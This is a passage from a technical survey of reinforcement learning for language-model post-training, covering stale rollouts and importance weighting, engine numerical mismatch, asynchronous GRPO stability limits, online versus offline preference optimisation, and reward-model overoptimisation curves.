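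In practice, token ratios are neither independent nor normally distributed. Many tokens are nearly certain under both policies, so their ratios are close to 1 and add little variance, but a few rare tokens have extreme ratios that can add more variance than a normal distribution would predict.

### What each remedy gives up

Practical remedies limit the weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the average squared gradient over a training run. The gradient is zero when small steps can no longer improve the policy. The bound has three terms. The first shrinks as the number of updates grows, the second is proportional to the learning rate times the mean square of the estimated gradient, and the third is the squared bias. A lower learning rate can therefore compensate for noisy updates but not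 for biased ones.

*Truncation* caps each weight at a fixed value. In the worked example, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, capping weights at 8 affects 1.8% of the responses and raises the effective share from 8% to 24%, but removes 16% of the total weight. *Dropping* those responses raises the effective share to 28% but removes 30% of the weight. Both methods take weight from responses that have become much more likely since sampling, so they underrepresent the policy's newest behaviour.

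Some systems drop responses that exceed a time limit or a maximum delay. He and colleagues point out that this can favour short responses, which finish sooner.

*Token-level ratios* weight each token's contribution by its own ratio instead of the product. At 0.1 per token, this gives an effective share of 99%. But each ratio corrects only for the choice of one token given the text before it, not for how often the current policy would have written that text or how the policy would continue after the token.

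*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the errors that arise when an old policy continues a sample differently from the current one. If an old policy starts a proof well but gets the rest wrong, the opening is penalized even if the current policy would have finished the proof. *COPC* corrects for this by reweighting the errors of a value-predicting network. In tasks where the policy could use tools, this raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 50.3% in mathematics and from 40.8% to 44.6% in web-style search. Without the reweighting, search performance fell sharply late in training.

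Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), another variant of GRPO, uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. In the worked example at 0.05 per token, this mean varies by about 0.16% from one response to the next. Using it removes almost all of the variance, along with almost all of the correction.

PPO's *clipping* takes effect only after the policy has moved far enough in the desired direction, so it doesn't limit large updates in two cases. At the first update on a batch, the policy hasn't changed since it sampled the responses, so the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one is exactly 1 and clipping can't prevent an oversized step. When a response scores below the baseline, the usual rule sets no upper limit on this ratio, so a response that has become much more likely can still dominate the update.

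He and colleagues propose scaling down the weights of a whole group of responses when their average exceeds a cap. Because the true weights average 1, the cap rarely applies in a large enough group, and the bias vanishes as the group grows. Capping each response separately leaves some bias at any group size. The group may need to be large, however. In the worked example, at 0.05 per token, the average of 16 weights still has a standard deviation of 0.84.

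### Where the staleness comes from

Even a simple training loop uses some stale rollouts, because developers often split a batch and make several updates with it. With four updates per batch, the last update uses rollouts from a policy three updates old.

*Asynchronous training* adds a longer delay. In a synchronous system, the whole batch waits for its slowest response, and a few responses from reasoning models or agents that call tools can take very long. An asynchronous system generates and trains at the same time, so it trains on responses from earlier versions of the policy. Responses in the same batch can have different delays. Some systems also load new weights into the sampling engine partway through a response, so a single response can come from several versions of the policy.

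The remaining source is numerical. Developers generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights but add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the results because computer arithmetic rounds at each step. The two programs then assign different probabilities to the same token, so the rollouts are off-policy even if the trainer uses them immediately.

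Researchers published a series of experiments on these problems in 2026. Nearly all of them used rewards that a program could compute, most often by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem.

### Removing the engine mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the effect of the numerical mismatch by eliminating it. Its sampling engine, VeXact, shares the training engine's model code and fixes the order of every addition, so both engines give every token exactly the same probability. The fixed order makes generation slower, so VeXact is mainly a reference for experiments.

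The cleanest comparison trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using plain REINFORCE with one update per batch, so the engines were the only source of staleness. With vLLM, training went well until about step 280. The average training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the reward on a held-out mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training kept improving, and the two rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534.

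The researchers then ran GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GRPO's ratio requires the probability of each token under the policy that wrote it, and there are two ways to get it. The trainer can recompute it, or it can use the number that the sampling engine recorded. Neither worked with vLLM:

- With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665.
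- With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.
- With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

Recomputing the probabilities gives the wrong ratio because the ratio then describes a policy that did not generate the samples. Using the recorded probabilities corrects the ratio but not the gradient, which is still computed from the training engine's version of the policy. An update that raises a token's probability in one engine may not raise it in the other. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17.3% of sampled tokens changed probability in the opposite direction from the one indicated by their scores, compared with none when using VeXact.

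This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run. VeXact training also stayed stable with other random seeds, a Llama model and a second mathematics dataset. Capping the token ratios between the two engines and dropping responses with a large accumulated mismatch kept vLLM training close to the VeXact result.

### Why rare tokens cause most of the trouble

The average mismatch per token in these experiments was small, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the mismatch can be largest for rare tokens. If rounding shifts each logit by at most ε, the log-probability of a token with probability *p* shifts by at most about 2ε(1 − p). For ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with 99% probability and 0.02 for one with 1%.

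The errors on rare tokens also don't average out, because the sampling engine is more likely to pick a rare token when rounding has raised that token's probability. Li and colleagues suggest excluding the least likely tokens from both sampling and training, for instance those less than about two millionths as likely as the top choice. Training then optimises a slightly different objective, but the worst errors disappear.

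The mismatch can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which ones process the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared corrections on three such models. They trained on school mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests and three seeds.

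| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token ratios with a fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Dropping tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap on the whole response's weight | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| A more precise 16-bit number format | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
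| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The last row is the researchers' own method. It caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is 1.02 for a token with a probability of 99% and about 3.1 for one with a probability of 10%. It beat the next best method on all three models, but by less than a point, which is smaller than some of the standard deviations between seeds. The order of the other methods changes from model to model.

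The choice of cap can affect accuracy much more than the table shows. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, it truncated 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% that their own rule truncated. The Qwen1.5 model's average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below its level before training. A low fixed cap mainly affects improbable tokens, which the policy apparently needs to learn from.

The mismatch also changes during training. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it grew along with gradient noise, and that cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept it small. At the higher rate, their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 300. Most of the importance-weight corrections they tried delayed the collapse but made it more complete, and the only correction that prevented it was capping token-level ratios. The VeXact results show that mismatch can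 start the instability, and these results suggest that the instability then increases the mismatch.

### How stale can the rollouts be?

The learning rate also determines how much delay a run can tolerate, because ten small updates may change the policy less than one large one. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations, which send the latest weights to the sampling engine. They used ordinary GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. The table gives the number of updates before the training reward collapsed. This number was the same for Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

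| Updates between synchronisations | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

A run was stable when the learning rate times the synchronisation interval was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep a run stable. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse depended only on the learning rate, and the product of the two was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

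Song and colleagues attribute the second pattern to the optimiser. Adam-type optimisers rescale each step, so once stale feedback starts to push the policy steadily in one direction, the policy moves a fixed distance per unit of learning rate. It therefore leaves the region where the old rollouts are informative once the learning rate summed over steps reaches a fixed total. This explanation depends on the direction persisting from one synchronisation to the next, which Song and colleagues did not prove.

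A team can easily mistake a delayed collapse for a stable run. With 32 updates between synchronisations, a run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ collapsed after 320 updates, although the reward rose at first. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the run remained stable for about 1,400 updates. The exact numbers won't carry over to other set-ups; for example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lasted twice as long at each rate that led to collapse. The researchers ran most settings only once and could date a collapse only to the nearest synchronisation.

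Better corrections extend the limit. Huang and colleagues found that the effective sample size fell first, followed by a jump in the KL divergence between the old and current policies and then a drop in reward. Their method, variance-controlled policy optimisation, responds to that first sign by multiplying the learning rate by

√( effective share now / effective share with fresh rollouts ).

If the share falls from 90% to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third. The method also chooses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted update, which gives more influence to responses with large weights and large gradients. It caps each response's weight at 8 but computes the effective sample size from the uncapped weights, because capping would hide the problem.

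| Task | Delay in updates | Accuracy, fresh rollouts | Accuracy, stale rollouts | GPU-hours, fresh | GPU-hours, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Asynchronous training reached about the same or better accuracy in every case, using 40 to 69% of the compute that synchronous training used. Part of the saving on the AIME competition problems came from stopping the asynchronous run after 220 steps instead of 300. The synchronous run used about 1.8 times as much compute per step, compared with 2.5 times overall. Training also remained stable in a stress test with a delay of 128 updates, but a delay that long has no practical benefit because the speed gain had already levelled off at 10.

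### Objectives that need no weights

Some researchers doubt that rollouts need to be nearly on-policy at all. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, but measure the distance from the policy μ that wrote the rollouts instead of from the starting model. The best policy π* then satisfies

β · log( π*(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) = β · log E_μ[ e^(r/β) ].

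The average in V is over μ's responses, so the existing rollouts are enough to estimate it. Training then uses ordinary least squares to adjust π so that the two sides of the equation match more closely. Suppose β is 1 and half the responses to a problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. Then V is 0.62, and the policy should make each correct response 1.46 times as likely as under μ and each wrong one 0.54 times as likely. These targets are right whichever policy supplied the samples, so the method has no importance weights and no products over tokens that could explode.

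In their mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues synchronised the engines every 50 updates and compared their method with weighted GRPO on rollouts at most one update old. Their method was more accurate on all three competitions, averaged over three runs, and was still stable at an interval of 100. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so at intervals of 50 and 100 the product of learning rate and interval was about 16 and 31 times the smallest product at which Song and colleagues saw a collapse. The two studies used different models and data, but a gap this large suggests that the stability limit is more a property of ordinary GRPO than of stale rollouts in general.

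In a programming experiment, the researchers updated the model about 400 times before sampling new responses. The model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO, after about 200,000 sampled responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. This comparison is less controlled than the one in mathematics because the researchers first removed problems that the model never solved, reported the best of four checkpoints, and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

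The method still needs new rollouts from time to time, because each round can only reweight responses sampled from μ. It does not go as far as training on a fixed preference dataset with no new samples.

### Stale rollouts with a learned reward

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) studied staleness with a learned reward in *Asynchronous RLHF*. Of the algorithms they compared, an online form of DPO tolerated stale rollouts best. It samples responses during training and uses the reward model to decide which is better. Larger policies tolerated more staleness than smaller ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot asynchronously was about 40% faster than training it synchronously, and the final model performed as well.

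Much of the later work should carry over, because the importance weights depend only on the two policies, not on where the reward comes from. Rounding differences between engines don't depend on the source of the reward either. Chatbot replies and summaries are usually much shorter than long chains of reasoning, which keeps the weights closer to 1. Many teams that use a learned reward also apply a KL penalty towards the starting model, whereas Huang and colleagues and Ritter and colleagues left it out. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in total, but doesn't directly limit how far it moves between synchronisations.

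Stability limits found with a checked reward may not carry over to a learned one. A checked reward is often the same for a whole group of responses. A learned reward gives nearly every response a different score, so GRPO gets an update from almost every prompt, including those where the differences are noise. Failures are also harder to diagnose with a learned reward. When a checked reward falls during training, the policy has got worse at the task. With a learned reward, unstable updates usually lower the score, while overoptimisation raises it and lowers the true reward, and both can happen in one run.

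### Signs of instability

| Signal | Change to look for | How useful it has been |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the probability ratios | Growing extremes, even if the average stays small | In Zhang and colleagues' run, the gap between engines widened at about the same time as accuracy fell, so it gave little warning |
| Effective sample size | A steady fall from its level with fresh rollouts | It fell before the reward did in Huang and colleagues' experiments |
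| Clip fraction, the share of tokens that PPO or GRPO clips | A rise, meaning that each batch moves the policy further | There is little evidence that it predicts collapse |
| Entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are | A rapid fall | It collapsed under GRPO in Ritter and colleagues' experiments, but not under their own method |
| Response length | A sudden jump | It tripled at around step 100 in Zhang and colleagues' runs, about 200 steps before the smaller model collapsed |
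| Similarity of successive gradients | A late rise | In Song and colleagues' runs near the stability limit, it rose only as the collapse began |

If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the ratio, the clip fraction and the usual estimates of KL divergence all miss the difference between the engines. In the VeXact comparison with recomputed probabilities, the KL estimates stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Recording the sampling engine's own probabilities and comparing them with the trainer's makes the difference visible.

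Response length is the most ambiguous signal. Longer responses increase the risk of instability, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the error from engine mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the length. But reasoning models also write more as they improve, and reward models often favour longer answers. Zhang and colleagues used the jump in length to decide when to lower the learning rate. Starting at 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurred, they repeatedly halved the rate, down to a tenth of its initial value. This kept both of their models stable, although they had chosen the factor of 1.8 from their own experiments.

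None of these signals has a threshold that works everywhere, so a team can get reference values from a short run with fresh rollouts. If a signal then drifts, temporarily synchronising more often shows whether delay is the cause. Lowering the learning rate is a less reliable test because it may only postpone the collapse.

### What fresh rollouts leave uncorrected

In the earlier example of a straight-line reward model, the line fitted at m = 0 gives a policy gradient of 2 at every value of *m*, although the true reward peaks at m = 1 and has a gradient of −1 at m = 1.5. Fresh rollouts let a team estimate the model's gradient precisely, and the policy then moves smoothly past the optimum. Stale rollouts with exact importance weights would give a noisy estimate of the same wrong gradient.

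Both problems involve the term 1 + χ², but χ² measures a different distance in each. In a large batch, the effective share is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² measures the distance between the current policy and the one that generated the rollouts. In Tang and colleagues' bound on reward errors, which contains √(1 + χ²), it measures the distance between the current policy and the source of the preference pairs. Synchronising the engines after every update keeps the first distance almost at zero but does not affect the second, which grows as the policy moves away from the preference data.

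Developers can also apply importance weights to the reward model's training loss, but this is a separate correction that weights the preference pairs. Fresh rollouts can improve the reward model only if a person or another model compares them and labels the better ones, creating new preference pairs.

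## Online or offline: whether training needs fresh samples at all

*Online* methods sample from the policy throughout training. *Offline* preference methods instead fit the policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The best known is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The paper reported that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and was at least as good at summarisation and dialogue. However, controlled comparisons in 2024 mostly favoured online training, and researchers still disagree about why.

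### The reward inside a policy

DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The first term is the policy's implicit reward. The second is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and nobody has to compute Z(x). Putting the implicit reward into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

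loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ] − β · log[ π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ] ).

Before training, both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and people prefer the chosen summary 73% of the time. To match that rate, the policy's implicit rewards for the two summaries must differ by 1, so the odds of the chosen summary over the rejected one must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If each summary is 40 tokens long, the policy can do this by making each chosen token 13% more likely and each rejected token 12% less likely.

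The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. A policy that makes the chosen summary 1,000 times less likely and the rejected one a million times less likely has the same loss as a policy that makes the chosen one 1,000 times more likely and leaves the rejected one's probability unchanged. In the first case, the lost probability goes to summaries that no labeller compared.

### Why a gap needs explaining

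Online training can fit its reward model to the same preference pairs that offline training uses. That model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and both optimisations are exact.

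Many of the experiments use online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of the policy's own responses, ranked by a frozen reward model. Training on these pairs updates only the policy, so they count as rollouts.

If the reward model was trained only on the original pairs, an advantage for online training means that sampling gets more out of the same information. But if the labels come from an answer key or a reward model trained on much more data, each new label adds information, so an online advantage is less surprising.

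### Coverage of the possible responses

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap by how well the starting model covers the responses that a trained policy might give. They assume that the responses in the preference pairs come from the starting model, and define two conditions:

- *Global coverage* requires π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt and response. Since some policy always gives any particular response, the starting model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C.
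- *Local coverage* requires the same only of policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model, with a constant that depends on that distance.

Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on the starting model's responses. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. If the learned reward never exceeds R in magnitude, online training needs only local coverage, because the best policy for a bounded reward stays within 2R/β nats of the starting model.

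An example with three responses, adapted from Song and colleagues' proof, shows how the two methods differ. The starting model gives A and B almost half the probability each, and C one in a billion. The true rewards are 0 for A and B and −1 for C, and β is 0.1, so the ideal policy barely differs from the starting model. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both A and B. Each then has a probability of 0.5 · e^(−0.1), or 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. The loss on a pair of A and B is the same as for the ideal policy, and the data almost certainly contain no pair with C.

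Online training with an equally accurate reward model does much better here. Even if the reward model gives C the highest score allowed, say 1, the KL penalty limits C to about 0.002% of the policy's responses. If the starting model never produces C, as in the original proof, the offline policy's KL divergence from it is infinite.

The proof shows that a bad policy can fit the pairs almost perfectly, but not that DPO training usually finds such a policy. The online guarantee can also be weak, because with R = 1 and β = 0.1 it has to cover policies up to 20 nats away, and the local constant can grow exponentially with that distance.

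Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which needed no labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. This was still below published PPO results in a similar set-up, so better control of the KL divergence seems to explain only part of the gap.

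### Training offline on the online run's data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested coverage in another sense, the variety of responses in the training data. They used four preference datasets, an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model and policies of 770 million parameters. The online and offline runs used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the log ratios towards a fixed target. Online training generally did better at equal KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset, even though the researchers tuned only the offline runs extensively.

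They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so they shuffled them. The offline policy now had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online one, but it mostly did little better than before. With light shuffling, performance held steady for a while before dropping sharply. The policy therefore needed to see the right responses at roughly the stage of training when it would have written them.

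However, the shuffled copy came close to the online result on the Chat Arena data, and it matched online training when the policy imitated the better response in each pair. On two of three tasks, the gap between the shuffled copy and online training also narrowed as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Variety of data may therefore explain more of the gap between online and offline training for large models, although purely offline training on the original data caught up more slowly.

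These results are consistent with the theorem by Song and colleagues. Even the shuffled data contain only a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so they still lack global coverage. A policy trained offline can move probability onto responses outside the data without being corrected, whereas a policy trained online soon samples such responses and the reward model scores them. The shuffling experiment is, however, evidence against the simpler claim that a more varied dataset would close the gap.

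Tang and colleagues also found that ranking pairs well and writing good responses are separate skills. When used as classifiers, offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the original pairs correctly. Online policies ranked slightly less than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. The probability of the chosen responses fell in every kind of run, most of all offline, which the DPO loss allows.

### Is judging easier than writing?

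Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward model for summaries is a simpler function than a good policy, so it can be learned more accurately from the same preference pairs. In that case, online training searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies.

They fine-tuned Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using DPO with the same settings in both arms. The reward model had the same starting weights and training pairs as the offline policy, plus one extra layer. For the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Online DPO won clearly with the same number of updates, and a further round of it also improved a policy that offline DPO had already trained. The researchers then tested rival explanations:

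| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Use the same KL regularisation in both arms | The gap remained |
| More samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the data for online DPO by adding prompts | The win rate barely rose |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only the starting policy's summaries, with GPT-4o labels | Online DPO still improved the offline policy |
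| Reward models generalise better to new responses | Compare accuracy on familiar data with best-of-N results | Reward models were already more accurate on familiar data, which itself needs explaining |

Two further experiments tested the prediction that online training loses its advantage when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point with two-word summaries, and it vanished when the true reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires that human-written summary, and a model that has it could copy it out.

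Both results fit the account, but both also have other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the preference data cover the two-word summaries better, and the coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy, which is better evidence that judging summaries is fairly simple.

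In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) support this account with a comparison that removes sampling. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter policies on dialogue pairs labeled by a gold reward model. The win rates shown below are averages of comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

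| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Offline DPO with a reward model's probabilities mixed into the labels | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds of new samples | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

The second method fits a reward model to the original pairs and uses its predicted probabilities to soften their labels. It closed half the gap without generating new responses. Replacing the reward model with a DPO policy's implicit reward made the results worse, so the benefit did not come from soft labels alone. In another test, the implicit reward could memorise randomly flipped labels, but a reward model built on the same network could not, as one would expect if the reward model favours simpler functions.

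### Semi-online training

The other half of the gap may come from fresh samples. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they copied the latest weights into the engine that generates responses. Training with occasional copying is called *semi-online*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and labelled mathematics responses with an answer checker and chatbot replies with a public reward model. Offline DPO used the starting model's own responses.

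| Method and updates between copies | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO, never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, 100 | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, 5 | not tested | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
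| GRPO, 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Semi-online DPO performed about as well as online DPO in mathematics and on AlpacaEval, but it fell seven points behind on Arena-Hard when the trained weights were copied to the generating model every 10 updates. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval results, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard results. This agrees with the light-shuffling result that samples have to be recent but need not come from the latest policy. Because the DPO loss has no importance weights, semi-online DPO also avoids the exploding weights that stale rollouts cause in policy-gradient training.

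All the DPO runs for a given task used the same labeller, so a difference between judging and writing cannot explain why offline DPO did worse. The experiment is therefore evidence that fresh samples have a separate benefit. However, each fresh sample also came with a new label from an answer key or an outside reward model, so the online runs received more information. For chatbot replies, the 1,000 training prompts were enough for only 32 updates, and an offline run of the full 1,500 updates would have repeated the same pairs about 47 times.

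*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why new labels help. In offline training, error falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, and the original data's coverage limits how fast. In on-policy training, a first batch of labels can produce a better policy, whose samples cover the best responses more fully, so the next batch of labels is more useful.

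### When offline training keeps up

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent winner with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results are win rates against the starting model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge on the dialogue data.

| Loss | Dialogue data, offline | Dialogue data, online | UltraFeedback, offline | UltraFeedback, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 68.9% |
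| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.9% | 73.8% |

On the dialogue data, an independent reward model scored the online version higher for all three losses, so the result depends on which judge is used. Many of the differences in win rate are also within the variation between runs or the sampling error.

How far the data is from the policy may explain part of the pattern. For the dialogue task, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses from the same dataset, and offline training did slightly better. For UltraFeedback, they had fine-tuned it on a different dataset, and online training did better with two of the three losses. Swamy and colleagues also found that offline DPO roughly matched a round of online DPO when all the pairs came from the starting policy.

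Starting close to the data isn't always enough. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO lagged behind online training even when it used the model's own responses. Offline training also lagged in experiments by Tang and colleagues, although their starting models had learned from responses in the preference data. Closeness matters most early, before the policy has moved. In a separate run by He and colleagues, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same small KL divergence. With more training, DPO's win rate peaked and fell, even as its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range tested.

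In offline training, better responses do not make up for being far from what the starting model would produce. Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs in which both responses came from a much stronger policy that had been fully trained online, and the result was only slightly better than the starting model. Training worked much better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

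When Swamy and colleagues cut the number of preference pairs, the advantage of online over offline training stayed at 10 to 12 points. A reward model fitted to a few pairs could mislead the policy, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that offline training does relatively well when preference data are scarce.

Iterative DPO can do worse than offline DPO when labels are very noisy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO still led by 54.4% to 49.1% with 30% of labels flipped. With 45% flipped, it fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. The iterative policy beat its own starting model only 17% of the time, because each round trained it on responses ranked by a reward model that had learned almost nothing useful.

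### Choosing a method

A team with a fixed set of human labels that can't afford more can start with offline DPO, especially if the responses came from its own starting model. If they came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. Fitting a reward model to the same pairs requires no new labels, and the results above suggest it often helps, either by softening the labels or by scoring new samples. Before using the reward model, the team should check that it ranks held-out pairs clearly better than chance.

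Semi-online training is a good default when an answer checker or a trusted reward model can label responses easily. Copying the weights to the generating engine every five or ten updates keeps most of the benefit of online training and lets the engine generate all the responses for an interval in parallel. The interval needs testing for each task, since 100 updates worked for mathematics but not for chatbot replies. Semi-online training also suits tasks outside language, such as protein design. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) used it with property predictors as the labellers, because fully online training would have needed much more engineering.

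Sampling can also be the main expense, for instance when an agent searches the web for many steps before it answers. To avoid this, *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent offline. The starting model attempted each task several times, a language model graded the attempts, and the best and worst attempts formed about 21,000 preference pairs. Such a batch matches the policy at the start of training, and the case for collecting another grows stronger as the policy moves away from that starting point. The team can judge whether it needs another batch by comparing new responses with earlier ones. Accuracy on the old pairs isn't enough to judge this, because it can keep rising after the responses have started to get worse.

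## Deciding how far to optimise against the reward model

Whether a team trains online or offline, optimising against fixed preferences eventually stops improving the true reward. The team can stop early, increase the KL penalty, reshape the scores or combine several reward models. Which of these is worth the effort depends on how the true reward usually changes during training, and most research on that question builds on the 2022 simulation by Gao and colleagues.

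### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of their proxy reward models, once with best-of-N sampling and once with PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

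best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients *a* and *b* are α and β in the paper, renamed here because β already stands for the penalty weight. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, *a* sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and *b* sets how quickly the gains diminish.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it can't be right when d is very small. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

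DPO follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the true reward and found that the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted DPO-type methods with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### Where each curve peaks

The gold score peaks where the derivative of R with respect to *d* is zero.

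| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | a − 2b·d | a − b − b·log d |
| Value of *d* at the peak | a / (2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | a² / (4b²) | e^(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / (4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |

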